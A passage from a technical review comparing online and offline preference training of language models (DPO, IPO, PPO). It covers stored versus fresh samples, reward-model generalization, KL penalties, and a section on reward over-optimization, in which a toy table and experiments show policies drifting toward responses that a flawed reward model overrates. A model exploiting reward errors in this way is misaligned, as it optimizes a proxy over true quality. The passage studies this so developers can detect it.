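Besides being fresher, though, the online pairs probably had more contrast than ordinary stored pairs, because each contained the best and worst of 25 summaries. Their labels also had none of the random noise of human choices. A further experiment by Swamy and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They built a new stored dataset from the supervised model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO from the same starting point. The stored pairs came from the starting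 policy, as in Tang and colleagues' more successful offline runs. However, GPT-4o both labeled these pairs and judged the final summaries, which may have favored offline DPO.

### Policy gradients on stored responses

The opposite test is to run a policy gradient without fresh samples. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* with 8,321 Python programs written for 609 problems. Each program came with a record of whether it had passed its tests. They grouped the programs in fours, with at least one correct and one incorrect program in each group. They then computed leave-one-out advantages, divided them by the group's standard deviation, and applied REINFORCE without probability ratios.

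This worked well for a short time. On MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems, the success rate rose 48% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 31% for a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on a single GPU.

The models collapsed when trained for longer. At one learning rate, the smallest Qwen model performed best after four passes over the data and solved no problems by the seventh. Anand and colleagues found that the advantages remained stable while the variance of the log-probabilities grew. That variance stayed below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates but exceeded 3,000 in two runs that collapsed.

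The form of the loss probably explains this. A program with an advantage of −1 contributes log π(y|x) to the loss, which falls without limit as the program's probability approaches zero. Training reuses the stored program on every pass, however improbable it becomes, and its weight never shrinks as it would under DPO.

The study shows that a policy gradient can produce some improvement from stored data, but it includes no matched run with fresh samples or with DPO. We therefore cannot tell how much performance was lost by training on stored data.

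### Possible explanations for the gap

Under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning and DPO have the same optimum. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this result that holds for any number of labels, however well they cover the possible responses. The proof still makes strong assumptions: exact optimization, a policy that can represent the optimum, and a reward model that can fit exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward.

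Fresh responses add no new information about human preferences, because their labels come from a model trained on the original labels. The gap must therefore come from how the same information is used in training.

Unequal tuning explains some of the conflict between early studies, as the APPS results show. It does not explain the whole gap, since Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline version and Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO. A fair test gives each method the same tuning budget and reports all the runs.

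**Wider coverage of prompts.** PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, but this cannot explain its lead in Ivison and colleagues' main comparison, where both methods used the same prompts. Separately, they trained PPO on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 46% to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from outside that dataset, probably because its scores were less reliable there. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO and also saw almost no improvement. Extra prompts seem to help when they match the target task and the reward model scores the responses reliably.

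Reward models may generalize better than policies used as classifiers. Tang and colleagues' preference models classified 70% to 90% of training pairs correctly, while their offline policies peaked at about 70%. On held-out pairs, Swamy and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward built from the policy's log-probabilities, and then DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model. The more accurate classifiers were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

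These networks had the same size, starting point and data, so it is not obvious why one would generalize better. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training may therefore find a simple reward function from relatively few labels, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas DPO searches over all policies directly.

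In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one was no better. This may not hold for other tasks. When Ivison and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 16 responses on several benchmarks, the average score rose by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But most of the larger model's advantage disappeared when they used the reward models for PPO, where the average was 62.2 with the smaller model and 62.8 with the larger one.

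The shuffled pairs are the clearest evidence that timing matters, because the same preference model supplied the labels in both runs. Better classification alone cannot explain the difference between the runs. Tang and colleagues also found that, among offline policies, accuracy on the stored pairs had little relation to response quality. Online policies produced better responses but ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly.

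Fresh pairs may help because they compare responses that the policy might currently give. They make better use of the information in the reward model, though they add no information about preferences.

Labeling fresh responses with DPO's own implicit reward could separate the last two explanations. If this closed the gap, a separate reward model would be unnecessary. In a partial version of this test, Swamy and colleagues sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and used DPO's implicit reward to choose the best. This improved the win rate, but a separate reward model still chose significantly better summaries. Both explanations therefore seem to contribute, at least for summarization, although the experiment selected among finished responses and did not train the policy on them.

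A policy gradient can estimate its KL penalty from the policy's own responses, so the penalty rises when the policy starts producing text that is unlikely under the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes its loss only on the stored pairs. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and in the only labeled pair, the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because it gives the second a probability of zero. The KL penalty would rule out this policy because the reference model never produces the third response.

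They use the example to prove that DPO permits policies that PPO does not. This strict separation depends on the third response having zero probability under the reference model, but a language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability. A reward model could then mistakenly score the third response very highly, and reinforcement learning could end up at the same bad policy. In practice, the methods differ mainly in how likely they are to find such a policy.

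The KL penalty is also unlikely to fully explain the gap between online and offline methods. Swamy and colleagues used the same form of regularization for online and offline DPO and still found a gap. They cite earlier work in which adding a KL penalty on fresh samples improved DPO, but not enough to match fully online methods.

### Over-optimization of the reward

A good gradient estimator helps optimize the reward it is given, including that reward's errors. If the reward model overrates a type of response, accurate updates make responses of that type more common.

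We can see the effect by adding a third response to the running example. Response C has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 5. The reward model scores A and B correctly, at 3 and 1. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. These are the results for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective exactly:

| β | KL divergence | Probability of C | Reward model's average score | True average reward |
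|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 2.98 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.57 | 4.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 4.59 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.01 |

At first, the true reward rises because the policy moves from B to A. Below a β of about 1, the policy moves mostly to C, and the true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. No baseline can prevent it here because the table assumes that training reaches the optimum without noise.

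DPO can make the same mistake without a separate reward model. If the labels covered every pair and reflected the same error about C, DPO's optimal policies would be the same as those in the table. Even if the labels did not include C, an update to A or B could change C's probability through shared parameters.

Researchers need a measure of true quality to observe over-optimization in real models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large preference model as a substitute for human judgment. They trained a smaller model on the large model's labels, trained the policy against the smaller model, and tracked the large model's scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. Tang and colleagues adapted this design for the experiments described above, replacing the reward scores with win rates.

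Both online and offline IPO improved at first and then got worse as the KL divergence grew, like the true reward in the table. Online IPO usually had a higher win rate at a given divergence, and it had a higher peak. But its preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which probably caused part of the later decline. The golden model is also learned, so any errors it shares with the smaller model would not show up in these curves.

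A better reward model can delay the decline. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO with their 70-billion-parameter reward model worked well with a β of 0.0325, while the 13-billion-parameter model needed 0.05. When training becomes harmful also depends on how quality is measured. With further PPO training, scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses, kept improving, but scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions.

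The collapse that Anand and colleagues observed in 2026 has a different cause. Their rewards came from recorded test results, so the policy was not exploiting a learned reward model. Long training on stored samples can therefore collapse even with a perfect reward.

Policy gradients and pairwise losses can both over-optimize. In the available curves, training on fresh responses does better than training on stored ones at the same distance from the reference model, but these curves compare two versions of IPO and do not show that a policy gradient is safer than a pairwise loss on fresh responses. When a method generates responses during training, developers can inspect them, measure the KL divergence and collect new labels where the reward model is failing. With offline DPO, developers have to generate responses separately to make the same checks.
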